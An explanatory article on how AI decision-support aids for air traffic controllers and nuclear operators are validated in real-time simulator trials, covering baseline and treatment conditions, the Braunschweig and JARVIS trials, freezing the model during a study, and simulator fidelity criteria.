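# Testing AI decision support with professional controllers in real-time simulators

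## What a simulator trial of an AI aid is and what it is asked to show

A controller, usually called an operator in nuclear plants, is a professional who supervises and directs a live system such as air traffic, a power grid, rail traffic or a reactor. An AI aid is software that predicts, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to the controller. Each warning or recommendation on the screen is called an advisory. Before an organisation introduces such software to live traffic or a running plant, it usually has working controllers try it in a real-time simulation, where they do their jobs at the speed of the real system. The trial is part of validation, which means gathering evidence that a system, together with its users, meets operational needs. Most published trials come from air traffic control, and most of the formal work on method comes from air traffic control and nuclear power.

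### One trial from the inside

In autumn 2023 seven air traffic controllers from Germany and Austria took part in a trial at a simulator in Braunschweig run by DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Two controllers normally share a sector of high-altitude airspace. The radar controller talks to the pilots, and the planner agrees handovers with neighbouring sectors. Europe is short of controllers, and the trial tested whether one person with six advanced decision-support tools could do the work of both (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025, *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*). Not all of the tools use machine learning, but a trial of a learned system would look much the same.

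The controller sits at a working position modelled on the one used for German upper airspace. The radar shows a sector over north-west Germany, from about 24,500 feet upwards, which the participants do not know from their own work. Pseudo-pilots, people who play the pilots, answer on the radio and steer the simulated aircraft, while other staff play the controllers of neighbouring sectors. The traffic and events follow a script called a scenario. A pilot might ask for a different altitude, read an instruction back wrongly, climb at a rate other than the one agreed, or report that a passenger is ill. Some aircraft are on courses that will bring them too close together unless someone intervenes. For most events, the script gives the pseudo-pilots a time window and several options, so that they can adapt to what the controller has done and the controller cannot learn which aircraft will cause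 trouble.

When the tools are on, a coloured circle marks any aircraft that the software predicts will come into conflict within five minutes. Another tool draws a new conflict-free route in green on request. Routine handover requests go through automatically if they create no conflict, and the controller sends most instructions by data link instead of by voice. The simulator records each aircraft's position and each radio call during the run. Every three minutes, the controller is prompted to rate their workload from 1 (underutilised) to 5 (excessive). After the run, the controller fills in longer questionnaires on workload and awareness of the traffic. The hour includes thirteen minutes for building up the traffic and winding it down, and the analysis covers the remaining 47.

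A run is one controller or crew working one scenario once under one condition. In Braunschweig, the researchers compared the tools against a baseline condition in which a pair of controllers worked without them. In the treatment condition, which European air traffic projects call the "solution", one controller worked with the tools. Both conditions used the same traffic with changed call signs, once at 40% and once at 80% of the sector's declared capacity, which is the most aircraft it may take in a given period. Each pair of controllers spent three days on site, with the first day for briefing and practice.

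The main safety measure was the number of separation infringements. In this airspace, an infringement occurs when two aircraft are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Hunger and colleagues counted seven infringements in eleven baseline runs and none in fourteen treatment runs.

### Where the trial sits among other methods

A real-time simulation is expensive, and a new tool should go through other tests before and after it. In March 2002 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, brought 33 practitioners together to write down how such exercises should run. *Best Practices for Human-in-the-Loop Validation Exercises* (Harvey, Buondonno and colleagues, 2003), which came out of that meeting, sets out the stages from first idea to daily use.

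The map starts with analytic modelling, meaning paper studies of risk, cost and feasibility. Next is fast-time simulation, in which a computer runs the traffic faster than real time, with models in place of people. Analysts can work through many situations cheaply and estimate delay, fuel burn or capacity. Because no controller takes part, this method cannot show what a person will do with an advisory. Real-time simulation can, and it follows first on a small scale and then on a large one. A small exercise might give a few controllers one new function to use. A large one can join control rooms, cockpit simulators and flight crews. In *Integrating Human Factors in Real-Time Simulations*, Kling, Papp and Rohács describe a platform at the Hungarian provider HungaroControl with 34 controller positions and 27 pilot positions. They would reserve exercises on that scale for mature concepts shortly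 before introduction.

After the simulator come field tests and then shadow mode, in which the new system runs on live data beside the old one without affecting operations. In an operational trial the system finally helps to control real traffic, at first in good weather and with few aircraft. Harvey and colleagues also match methods to five steps of maturity:

| Step | Stage of the concept | Typical methods |
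| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | Basic principles | Interviews, task analysis, walkthroughs, analytic studies |
| V2 | Initial proof of concept | Fast-time modelling, prototypes, part-task simulation |
| V3 | Pre-operational demonstration | Part-task and full-mission simulation |
| V4 | Factory acceptance | Full-mission simulation, shadow mode, operational trials |
| V5 | Onsite validation | Shadow mode, operational trials |

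Real-time simulation thus spans the three middle steps, and a report of "successful validation in a simulator" can mean anything from a usable prototype to a finished product. Teams may also run steps in parallel, repeat them or leave some out. The earlier steps are still useful, because a model's predictions can serve as hypotheses for the simulation. If controllers then perform very differently from the prediction, something is wrong with either the model or the simulation, and it is better to learn this before anyone quotes the result.

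European projects work within a related framework, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco (2006), in *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)*, already called it a "standard" for all European air traffic research. Recent trials, including the one in Braunschweig, still use it as a reference. Its suitability for AI is less settled. An EU research call on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, describes the methodology as successful in industrial research but invites work on adapting it to much higher levels of automation.

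### Exploring, comparing and demonstrating

Two trials at the same step can have quite different purposes. Harvey and colleagues loosely sort exercises into exploratory, inferential and demonstrative ones. Exploratory exercises, such as pilot studies and rapid prototypes, test whether an idea is workable. Inferential exercises are meant to detect a difference between systems, so they need tight experimental control and data fit for statistical analysis. Demonstrations show future users the look and feel of a system, usually late in development, to confirm that they accept it, and have few or no data requirements.

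A demonstration normally shows controllers working only with the new aid, so it cannot establish that they have fewer infringements with the aid than without it. If twelve controllers each work an hour with the aid and every aircraft stays safely apart, nobody can tell whether they would have done just as well with the same traffic and no aid. Adding an hour with the old system in the morning is not enough, because differences in traffic, practice or instructions could account for a better afternoon unless the organisers kept all three comparable. A demonstration can support a more modest claim, for instance that controllers managed to use the tool and were willing to go on using it. Harvey and colleagues found demonstrations common and wanted to see more inferential studies.

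A trial can have features of both an exploratory and an inferential study, whatever it is called. Hunger and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept, carried out on a demonstrator. They gave both conditions the same traffic, varied the order of the scenarios between pairs and tested differences statistically, as an inferential study would, but their sample of seven people is more typical of an exploratory study.

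### Integrated system validation and its four kinds of validity

Nuclear regulators have thought hardest about how simulator results apply to real plants, since nobody can stage an accident in a working reactor to test the crew. In their procedure, called integrated system validation, professional crews work through a range of conditions in a full-scope simulator of the control room, and evaluators judge whether performance stays within acceptable limits. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, compare it to a factory acceptance test, except that the criteria centre on how operators perform with the system rather than on hardware or software reliability. They also think the industry relies on it too heavily. They want evaluation to start much earlier in the design, since a test at the very end suits a new plant better than an old one whose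 owner replaces the controls piece by piece.

The reasoning behind the procedure comes from *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), a Brookhaven National Laboratory report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the report, no test can prove that a design will perform acceptably in every real circumstance. As with a scientific theory, evaluators can say at most that the design withstood a serious attempt to invalidate it. They may pass a design that later performs unacceptably in the plant, or reject one that would have performed acceptably. To limit both errors, O'Hara and colleagues adapted four kinds of validity from research methodology. Each supports a different part of the inference from test to plant, and a weakness in any of them weakens the whole inference.

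System representation validity, or external validity, is how well the test matches the real world. Some parts of a control room stay the same from day to day, such as the displays and the behaviour of the plant, and the simulator must closely match these in the respects that matter, which is called fidelity. People and events vary, so evaluators have to sample them. A trial lacks this validity if it uses engineers in place of plant operators, an example O'Hara and Wachtel give in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*. Even if the simulator is a perfect copy, the results describe engineers rather than operators.

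Poor measures can also weaken a trial. Performance representation validity (construct validity, in research terms) is the degree to which the measures capture what matters for safety. O'Hara and Wachtel give the example of a single heart-rate reading, which misses how heart rate changes as a scenario unfolds.

Test design validity corresponds to internal validity, meaning that the procedure must allow evaluators to attribute what they saw to the system itself. If all crews get the easy scenarios first, they reach the hard ones only after hours of practice with the new displays. Their results on the hard scenarios then reflect both the quality of the design and the benefit of practice, and no later analysis can cleanly separate the two.

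Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the inference. In the Braunschweig trial, Hunger and colleagues state that the difference between seven infringements and none is not significant. With so few participants, a bad hour for one or two of them could produce much of the gap. Hunger and colleagues nevertheless write that the concept, as tested, increases safety. The counts are encouraging but do not establish this.

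This framework is still the current one in the United States. The NRC's staff review control rooms using *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, whose third revision dates from November 2012. The latest revision of the companion guidelines on interfaces (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still refers to that edition for the detailed review procedures. Guidance for novel reactor types, in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, also refers to it, but concentrates the review on the human actions that matter most for safety. The engineering association IEEE (2022) publishes a separate guide to validation at nuclear facilities, IEEE 2411.

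### Why testing the algorithm alone is not enough

Even a very accurate conflict predictor needs to be tested with controllers. Engineers used to treat a complex system as validated once they had shown that its components were reliable. O'Hara and colleagues reject this practice because a system's performance depends on how its parts interact, and people are among the parts. Accuracy figures for the software alone don't show whether a controller will notice a correct advisory in time to use it or catch a wrong one before it does harm.

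Controllers must hand each aircraft to the next sector at an agreed altitude. In the Braunschweig data, single controllers with the tools missed this altitude an average of 5.8 times per run in light traffic, against 4.3 for pairs without them. In heavy traffic the single controllers missed it less often, 9.3 times against 10, and neither difference was significant. Hunger and colleagues suggest that single controllers did worse in light traffic because the tool that highlighted conflicts did not highlight exit altitudes, and the planner who would normally have caught the mistake was no longer there. If they are right, the software did everything its designers had specified, but nobody in particular had taken over the planner's job of catching these mistakes. A test of the software against recorded traffic would not have uncovered that problem.

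Conversely, a weak aid can look safe in a trial because the controllers worked around it. O'Hara and Wachtel point out that skilled operators can often make up for a poor design, though their workload may rise as a result. They therefore want evaluators to measure workload and situation awareness alongside the state of the plant.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a British project in which, by contrast, the software works alone. The researchers turned the basic course that NATS, the British air traffic provider, gives its trainees into an examination for AI agents. An agent controls simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen, while instructors watch and grade it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Trainees are also marked on communication and on human factors,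 such as resilience after a mistake, but the researchers have left both out for now. The agents send their instructions through a software interface instead of speaking to a pseudo-pilot. This is a demanding test of whether an agent can control traffic, but no controller has to read the agent's advice, decide whether to believe it and act on it while busy with something else. An aid built on such an agent would still need a trial with controllers, though a poor grade could make that expense unnecessary.

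European aviation rules are moving in the same direction but are not finished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1) from AI that takes decisions or actions under their oversight (Level 2) and from advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). An aid that leaves the decision to the controller belongs to Level 1. According to EASA (2026), its guidance of March 2024 covers the first two levels. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. On 3 June 2026 it published a further draft of the guidance, extended to Level 3, for ten weeks of consultation. In September 2026 it still described both texts as proposals. The agency warns that people may trust an AI system's output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask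 an applicant, among other things, whether the role expected of the human is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

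## Choosing the baseline and the treatment conditions

A count of separation infringements from a simulator means little on its own. In Braunschweig, the pseudo-pilots and the staff playing neighbouring controllers deliberately ignored mistakes that a real pilot or colleague would have queried. Hunger and colleagues therefore recorded more mistakes than they would expect in live traffic, and they used the counts only to compare conditions. Evaluators could instead compare a count with a fixed safety limit, but they would need an analytical model of the risk, and such models have large uncertainties. Comparing conditions requires no such model, but it can reveal only the effect of whatever differs between them.

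### Five conditions to choose from

To isolate the AI, the organisers need two conditions that differ in the AI and in nothing else. Suppose a provider wants to introduce a learned aid that suggests a new heading or altitude whenever two aircraft are on course to come too close. The suggestions appear in a new window on a larger screen. If controllers do better with all this than with their present equipment, the learned model may be the reason, but so may the screen. The organisers have roughly five conditions to choose from:

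| Condition | What the controller works with | What an advantage of the full aid over it would reflect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's system | Present equipment and procedures | Everything that changes on introduction |
| Today's system with non-AI support | Present equipment plus ordinary help, such as a conventional conflict alert | What the new package adds to cheaper help |
| New interface, AI off | New screen and layout, no advisories | The advisories |
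| Rule-based adviser | New interface, advisories from fixed rules | The learned model |
| Full aid | New interface, advisories from the AI | (the treatment itself) |

Any trial meant to support a decision to introduce the aid should include today's system as a baseline, because the provider has to know whether the work will become more or less safe. However, this comparison does not reliably show what caused any change. Adding non-AI support to the baseline helps the provider judge whether a learned model is worth its cost, since the provider may not need one if a conventional alert brings most of the benefit.

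Switching the AI off in the new interface can be a misleading baseline, because designers usually build such an interface around the advisories. Without them, the controller may face an empty window and a confusing layout. Performance could then fall below its level with today's system, and part of the AI's measured benefit would only make up for the loss caused by the new interface. A trial with this condition should therefore also include today's system.

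The rule-based adviser is the most demanding baseline for the AI, since controllers get advice in the same form and at the same moments, and only the source of the advice differs. Developers have to write the rules carefully, because a poor rule set makes any learned model look good. If there is time for only three conditions, the best choice is probably today's system, the rule-based adviser and the full aid. Comparing the rule-based adviser with today's system then measures the combined effect of the interface and the advice, and comparing the full aid with the rule-based adviser measures what learning adds.

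A run with nobody in control is an easy extra reference to add. Hunger and colleagues ran both of their traffic samples with no controller, and aircraft missed their agreed exit altitude 16 times in light traffic and 27 times in heavy traffic. With controllers, the heavy-traffic average was 10 misses for pairs and 9.3 for single controllers. The difference between those averages is small compared with the 27 misses without a controller, and both arrangements prevented most of those errors.

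### Measuring a baseline before the treatment exists

In 1995 the FAA measured how controllers worked with the radar display then standard in its en route centres, and in 1997 it did the same for the replacement. *Air Traffic Control System Baseline Methodology Guide* (Allendoerfer and Galushka, 1999) describes the method. Researchers measured safety, capacity, performance, workload and usability for each display, asked the controllers how realistic the simulation was, and then compared the two sets of figures. In one sector, controllers moved the text labels attached to aircraft an average of 111 times with the new display and 58 times with the old one, and the other three sectors showed the same pattern. A review team that included participants from both simulations explained that labels on the new display hid more of the picture, so controllers kept moving them aside.

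The two simulations were about two and a half years apart, however, and more than the display had changed. In 1995 the participants took turns playing the pilots. Allendoerfer and Galushka advise against this, partly because some controllers in that role had changed headings and altitudes without instruction as a joke on their friends. The 1997 laboratory used dedicated pseudo-pilots. The earlier simulation also had fewer runs per scenario, which made some of its data unreliable. The guide therefore recommends measuring both systems in one exercise, with the same controllers working the same scenarios and alternating between systems. Such an exercise is long and expensive, but Allendoerfer and Galushka expect it to cost less than organising two.

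A baseline also has to represent real work. *Display System Replacement baseline research report* (Allendoerfer, Galushka and Mogford, 2000) describes a simulation for the replacement display in which ten controllers from the Washington centre worked four sectors of that centre's airspace, with traffic from a day busier than 90% of days. But the person playing the neighbouring sectors did not know one of the agreements between facilities, and accepted aircraft at altitudes that a real neighbour would have refused. Such leniency makes the baseline too easy. If a new aid helps controllers avoid sending aircraft at the wrong altitude, the comparison will not show the benefit, because the mistake has no consequences in either condition.

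The second person at a working position is particularly hard to represent. According to FAA (1995), the first simulation gave a meaningful picture of the radar controller's work but only a partial one of the work of the radar associate, who assists the controller. A trial of software meant to replace the second person depends heavily on how well the baseline represents that person's work.

A baseline can be a planned system instead of today's. In *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation (OAIP)*, Zingale, Woroch and colleagues (2021) measured a set of tools that the FAA planned to add to its en route displays, as separate programmes had designed them. The tools included a conflict probe on the radar controller's screen, speed advice for arriving aircraft, reroutes, data link and electronic coordination between sectors. The treatment, a redesigned version of the same tools,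 was to follow in a later phase.

Zingale and colleagues tested sixteen controllers from nine centres in groups of four, giving each group a week of training and a week of test runs. The controllers worked two sectors in moderate traffic and in traffic about 30% above the level at which the FAA alerts supervisors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a radar associate. The tools stayed the same throughout, and half of the aircraft always had data link, so the researchers could measure the effect of the second person separately from that of the tools. In the lower sector, controllers accepted incoming aircraft about 105 seconds before the boundary when working alone and about 116 seconds before it when working with an associate.

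These figures also indicate which measures could show an improvement later. After the researchers removed cases caused by the simulation, only four losses of separation remained, all from one team working without associates in its first four test runs. With so few, a better design could hardly produce a detectable reduction. Tool use leaves more room for improvement. Half of the controllers never interacted with the conflict probe on the radar screen, though they may have looked at its warnings, and 70% of the responses to the speed-advice tool were rejections.

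Some of those rejections had little to do with the design. The controllers found the sector too small and too close to the airports for speed advice to work, and the simulated tool sometimes proposed routes through restricted airspace because its software could not account for it. If the researchers fix this fault before they test the redesign, acceptance may rise for that reason alone. To separate the effect of the fix from that of the redesign, they would have to test the original design again alongside the new one. The comparison would still not show whether either version is better than what controllers have now, because today's system was not among the conditions.

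### What changed in the Braunschweig trial

The safety results from Braunschweig look clear when set out by condition:

| Condition | Traffic (% of declared capacity) | Runs | Infringements | Average per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two controllers, no support tools | 40% | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two controllers, no support tools | 80% | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| One controller, six tools, data link | 40% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
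| One controller, six tools, data link | 80% | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives averages, and one run can contain several infringements, so fewer than 86% of the heavy-traffic baseline runs may have contained one. The numbers of runs differ because each of the three pairs worked the heavy-traffic baseline twice, swapping roles, and the light-traffic baseline once. The seventh controller worked each once, partnered with an air traffic expert who was not a participant. In the heavy-traffic cases, the aircraft came within about 3 nautical miles of each other on average, and the infringements lasted about 29 seconds.

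Hunger and colleagues counted a case only if the vertical distance fell below 800 feet, because an aircraft can appear 200 feet off its assigned altitude on radar and still legally be at that altitude. This rule removed seven marginal cases, five of them from treatment runs. Leaving them out is reasonable, since all seven pairs of aircraft were at least 988 feet apart vertically. But with a strict 1,000-foot limit, there would have been nine cases in the baseline runs and five in the treatment runs, instead of seven and none.

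The harder problem is identifying what caused the difference. The treatment took away one controller and added six tools. These were the conflict highlighting, the route generator, the automatic acceptance of conflict-free coordination requests (such as one for a new exit altitude), a timeline of aircraft about to leave the sector, a map of expected traffic density, and sounds that announced events such as a new arrival. The treatment also assumed that every aircraft could receive the most common instructions by data link. Radar controllers in the pairs spent 14% of the run talking on the radio in light traffic and 22% in heavy traffic, while single controllers spent 2% in both.

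The scripted mishaps also differed between conditions. In the baseline, a pilot might read an instruction back incorrectly, and the controller had to catch the error by ear. In the treatment, a data-link failure replaced the readback error, and the software highlighted the affected aircraft. Hunger and colleagues consider the added workload roughly equal, but a highlighted failure is surely easier to notice than an incorrect readback.

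They suspect that the conflict highlighting in particular prevented infringements, and they call data link the main enabler of the whole concept. Both may be true, but no controller worked with only one of the two. Pairs in heavy traffic had 0.86 infringements per run. Data link alone might have brought that figure to zero, with the tools contributing nothing. The published counts would be the same if data link had done nothing, the loss of the second controller had doubled the figure, and the tools had then eliminated the infringements.

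The gap between the treatment and current practice adds to the difficulty. Pilots today usually take about two minutes to answer a data-link message, whereas the pseudo-pilots answered about as quickly as they would by voice. The favourable result therefore applies to a future in which all aircraft have the equipment and all crews respond promptly. An unfavourable result would have been just as hard to interpret, because people who have worked one way for years make errors out of habit when they switch to another. Allendoerfer and Galushka discuss this problem, which is called negative transfer.

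Hunger and colleagues acknowledge many of the trial's limits and want follow-up studies to confirm the results. The planner in the baseline had only an electronic tool with a few coordination options, so the pair could not work together as a real pair does. Participants worked in a sector and on a system that were not their own. The trial covered only upper airspace and left out weather, military traffic and failures of the support tools. Some of the workload results conflict, and the results do not support conclusions about traffic at 100% of declared capacity.

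Comparing packages is still useful to a provider that would introduce the whole package at once, because the comparison addresses the decision that provider faces. But a provider cannot install data link in other companies' aircraft. If most of the benefit comes from data link, the provider needs to know that before it removes the second controller. Hunger and colleagues expect that wide use of data link would also help pairs of controllers.

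### Conditions that would separate the causes

Two further conditions would go a long way. In the following sequence, each step changes one thing, and the trial in Braunschweig contained only A and D:

| Condition | Controllers | Data link | Six tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Two | No | No |
| B | Two | Yes | No |
| C | One | Yes | No |
| D | One | Yes | Yes |

If each letter stands for the average result in that condition, the total difference splits into three parts:

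D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

The first bracket is the effect of data link, the second is the effect of removing a controller, and the third is the effect of the tools. Condition B resembles what Allendoerfer and Galushka call an operational concept baseline, in which controllers keep the original equipment but work under new procedures. In condition B, the pair would keep its displays and division of labour and gain only data link.

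Each pair in Braunschweig completed seven runs in two days, three as a pair and four as single controllers. With heavy traffic only, testing all four conditions would have taken eight runs, just one more: two with swapped roles in each of A and B, and one per controller in each of C and D. The organisers would have given up the light-traffic runs, but those are less informative about the tools. Hunger and colleagues cite an assumption from earlier research that a second controller adds 60% to a sector's capacity. If so, one controller without new tools could handle 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the pair's traffic, which is well above 40% but below 80%. Condition C at 80% might overwhelm some participants, which is acceptable in a simulator and would show how much the tools are needed.

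The weakness of this sequence is that it measures the tools only for a single controller who already has data link. Tools can depend on each other. Zingale and colleagues report that controllers in the FAA simulation found the reroute function most helpful when they could send the new route by data link, and doubted that anyone would use the arrival-metering functions without data link. A fifth condition, a pair with both data link and the tools, would show whether the tools help two people as much as one.

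The organisers would need eight conditions at each traffic level to test every combination of two staffing levels, data link on or off, and tools on or off. Switching each of the six tools on or off separately would give 64 combinations of tools alone. A more realistic plan is to remove one tool at a time from the full set, beginning with the one the designers believe matters most, which in Braunschweig would be the conflict highlighting.

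Nuclear plants face the same problem when they modernise. Roth and O'Hara studied a conventional control room that received computer-based procedures, an advanced alarm system and a graphic display of plant information. A before-and-after comparison in such a plant measures the combined effect of all three. If the owner installs them in stages, each stage can serve as the baseline for the next.

DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes the next step, a virtual partner called the Digital Interactive Radar Controller that is intended to support a person working a sector alone. As before, comparing it with a pair of controllers who have no tools would mix the AI's effect with the effects of everything the 2023 trial had already changed. Condition D, a single controller with data link and the existing tools, would be the better baseline for measuring what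 the virtual partner adds.

### The three conditions of the JARVIS trial

A March 2025 trial at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, came closer to isolating the AI's effect. It was part of JARVIS, which SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, lists as an industrial research project running from June 2023 to May 2026. Eight licensed en route controllers, each with more than ten years of experience, took part, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace.

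The aid consists of two programs. TESLA, made by Airbus Defence and Space, predicts conflicts and proposes alternative routes that avoid them. CORA ranks these routes by what controllers are likely to prefer. ENAC (2025) describes three conditions. The reference condition uses TESLA only. In the intermediate version, CORA's ranking follows expert judgment. In the full version, an AI model trained to reflect controllers' preferences and behaviour produces the ranking.

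The intermediate version separates the effect of ranked advice from the effect of using AI to produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers take 50 seconds to resolve a conflict in the reference condition, 40 with the expert ranking and 38 with the AI. A trial with only the first and last conditions would show a 12-second improvement with AI. The middle condition shows that 10 of those seconds come from having ranked advice, which experts could have supplied without machine learning. Staffing and equipment need not change between the conditions, so the comparison avoids the main difficulty of the Braunschweig trial.

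The public accounts differ on what controllers saw in the reference condition. Unmanned Airspace writes that they used TESLA only to detect conflicts. ENAC says they had "only TESLA features", and its description of TESLA includes resolution. If controllers in the reference condition saw no proposed solutions, the next step added both the proposals and their ranking. If they already saw the proposals, it added only the ranking, and we would expect a smaller effect. Readers would need a full report of the trial to know which was the case before they could interpret the difference. The trial also had no condition without TESLA, so it cannot show whether TESLA improves on equipment that lacks it.

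ENAC planned another session for May 2025 and promised results by the end of that year, but apparently neither ENAC nor its partners have published them. For now, JARVIS is an example of well-chosen conditions but provides no evidence about how well the AI works.

### Freezing the AI for the whole trial

All of these comparisons assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the study. Allendoerfer and Galushka accept only relatively stable systems for a baseline study, and they ask researchers to record settings and configurations during the study because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards. They had display hardware in mind, but the rule matters even more for a learned model, which developers can retrain without any visible change on the screen. If they retrain it halfway through a study of twelve controllers, the first six and the last six will have tested different products,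 and the average over all twelve won't be an accurate result for either product.

The organisers should keep the model, its training data, its thresholds for issuing advisories and the display software unchanged throughout the trial, and store a version number with every run. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the contract has to rule out updates during the trial. If the aid learns from the controller during use, the organisers can turn this learning off or start every run from the same saved state. If adaptation is part of the product, they can instead include it in the condition and give every participant the same fixed period of it.

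Fixing the training data also lets researchers keep the trial's scenarios out of it. This is necessary because a model that has already seen the scenarios, with the solutions controllers chose, will give better advice than it could in unfamiliar traffic. The same caution applies to the people who supply the data. ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024) reports that the organisers collected training data for JARVIS between May and July 2024. An aid that imitates controllers' preferences may suit the people who supplied the data better than it suits others, so a trial report should state whether any of them also took part as test subjects.

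Developers still need a chance to improve the aid, which they can do in a rehearsal before the trial. ENAC held such a session in early March 2025 and later called it a dry run. The title of its announcement was a question about how the team could fine-tune the assistant (ENAC, 2025). The final comparison should exclude data from a rehearsal. If the team also adjusts the model between two later sessions, it should analyse those sessions separately.

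Sometimes a fault appears during the trial. In Braunschweig the electronic coordination system failed in some runs, and Hunger and colleagues left the affected data out of their analysis of exit altitudes. In light traffic, this cut the baseline from four runs to three and the treatment from seven to five. If developers have to repair a fault in the AI, the safest course is to start again with new controllers in all conditions. Repeating only the treatment would mean comparing one group's baseline results with another group's treatment results.

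Retraining the system after the trial raises the same issue, because the results apply to the version that controllers used. As a first check, developers can feed the recorded traffic to both versions and compare their advisories. If the advisories differ often, or differ in the most important conflicts, the provider needs to bring controllers back into the simulator.

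## Choosing the simulator and the controllers

Once the organisers have settled the conditions and frozen the AI, they still need a simulator and controllers. The simulator represents the working control room, and the dozen or so participants represent everyone who will later use the aid. If either is unrepresentative, even a careful comparison can give the wrong answer.

### Fidelity as a list of attributes

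Engineers often describe a simulator as having low, medium or high fidelity, and cockpit simulators carry certification levels from A to D. Harvey and colleagues find such labels easy to apply but too crude, because the fidelity a study needs depends on its question. In their example, two cockpit simulators have the same instruments and displays, but only one can move. The two differ in fidelity for a study of motion sickness but not for a study of display layout.

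They therefore break fidelity down into attributes. Some are physical, such as the look of the screen, and others are functional, such as the way a simulated aircraft climbs. An attribute with no bearing on the question adds nothing, however realistic it is. To decide whether an available simulator is good enough, the organisers go through four steps:

1. List the attributes that matter for the objectives of the study.
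2. Ask users or other experts to rate the importance of each attribute from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).
3. Run a representative scenario and have them rate how well the simulator performs on each attribute, again from 1 to 7.
4. Compare the two ratings. If any attribute with an importance of 4 or more scores below 4 for performance, the simulator is not adequate for this study.

In an example from Harvey and colleagues, a simulator scores 7 for its aircraft symbols but 1 for its climb rates, and both have an importance of 7. They reject the simulator because excellent symbols cannot make up for unrealistic climb rates.

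The method also works for AI aids, provided that the list covers what the software receives and produces as well as what the controller sees. Suppose the organisers want to know whether controllers have fewer separation infringements with a learned conflict adviser than with a rule-based one. With invented ratings, the result might look like this:

| Attribute | Importance | Performance | Finding in the test run |
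| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft symbols and labels | 7 | 7 | Same display software as in the control room |
| Climb and descent rates | 7 | 5 | Realistic for most aircraft types |
| Pilots' replies by radio | 5 | 4 | Clear and prompt, with few requests to repeat |
| Errors in radar and flight data | 6 | 2 | Adviser receives exact positions |
| Delay before an advisory appears | 6 | 5 | 3 seconds, against 4 on live data |
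| Share of wrong advisories | 7 | 2 | 1%, against 6% on live data |
| Room lighting | 2 | 3 | Brighter than in the control room |

The simulator's poor lighting hardly matters here. It is unsuitable because it has too few data errors and too small a share of wrong advisories, and both problems probably have the same cause. Live radar positions contain errors, the wind differs from the forecast, and ground systems don't have each aircraft's exact weight. This simulator includes none of these errors. It may even calculate climbs with the same formulas that the adviser uses to predict them, which would make those predictions almost always right. If the adviser issues 50 advisories an hour, controllers would see three wrong ones an hour on live data but only one every two hours in the simulator.

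The organisers can fix this by adding errors copied from recordings of live data, and by simulating aircraft weights and winds that are not supplied to the adviser. They then rate the simulator again.

Controllers are good judges of climb rates and radio talk, but few could tell from the screen that the adviser's data are too clean. For data errors, delay and advisory quality, engineers should base the ratings on measured differences between the simulator and the live system. The organisers should set the importance ratings before anyone tests the simulator. Otherwise, a team with only one simulator could avoid rejecting it by giving its weakest attribute a 3 for importance.

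### The stricter nuclear criteria

Nuclear evaluators have less freedom to call an attribute unimportant. For the validation of a main control room, O'Hara and colleagues set seven criteria:

| Criterion | What the simulator should reproduce |
| --- | --- |
| Interface completeness | The whole interface, including parts that the scenarios do not require |
| Physical fidelity | The appearance and layout of alarms, displays, controls, procedures and communications |
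| Functional fidelity | Every function and operating mode of the interface |
| Data completeness | Data on all plant systems that the crew monitors or controls from the room |
| Data content | Values from a model that accurately reflects the reference plant |
| Data dynamics | The response times and delays of the real control room |
| Environment | Lighting, temperature, humidity and noise, including noise from computers and ventilation |

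Including displays that no scenario requires is useful because a crew facing an unfamiliar fault has to work out where to look, and a simulator with only the relevant displays would reveal part of the answer. The criterion for data dynamics applies directly to AI. If an aid takes eight seconds to produce a recommendation on the plant's computers, it should take eight seconds in the simulator too, even if the laboratory has faster machines.

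The requirements are looser outside the main control room. According to O'Hara and Wachtel, the need to simulate a remote control station depends on how important the actions there are for safety, how complex they are and how much the test depends on their exact timing. A mock-up can be enough, and a paper analysis is enough for simple, less critical actions. If operators would have to put on protective clothing first, the scenario has to allow time for that. The evaluators check the simulator against all these criteria before the first validation run.

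The two approaches differ because an air traffic study may address one narrow question about a prototype, whereas integrated system validation assesses a finished control room as a whole. Harvey and colleagues also expect the required fidelity to rise as a concept matures. For an AI aid close to introduction, organisers would do well to start from the nuclear list and justify each omission.

### Familiar or generic airspace

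A simulator can present the sector where the participants work or one that none of them knows. Harvey and colleagues recommend considering "generic airspace", an invented sector that is easy to learn. The organisers can then recruit a few controllers from each of many centres instead of taking them all from one, and all participants start with the same knowledge of the sector. The organisers can also place weather, terrain and restricted zones wherever the research question needs them. An unfamiliar sector may also help controllers set aside current habits when they try out a future way of working.

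But generic airspace takes effort to build, and its results are harder to apply to any particular centre. Harvey and colleagues advise against using it to test a specific procedure at a specific facility. The nuclear criteria rule out a generic plant at the validation stage, because the model has to reflect the reference plant.

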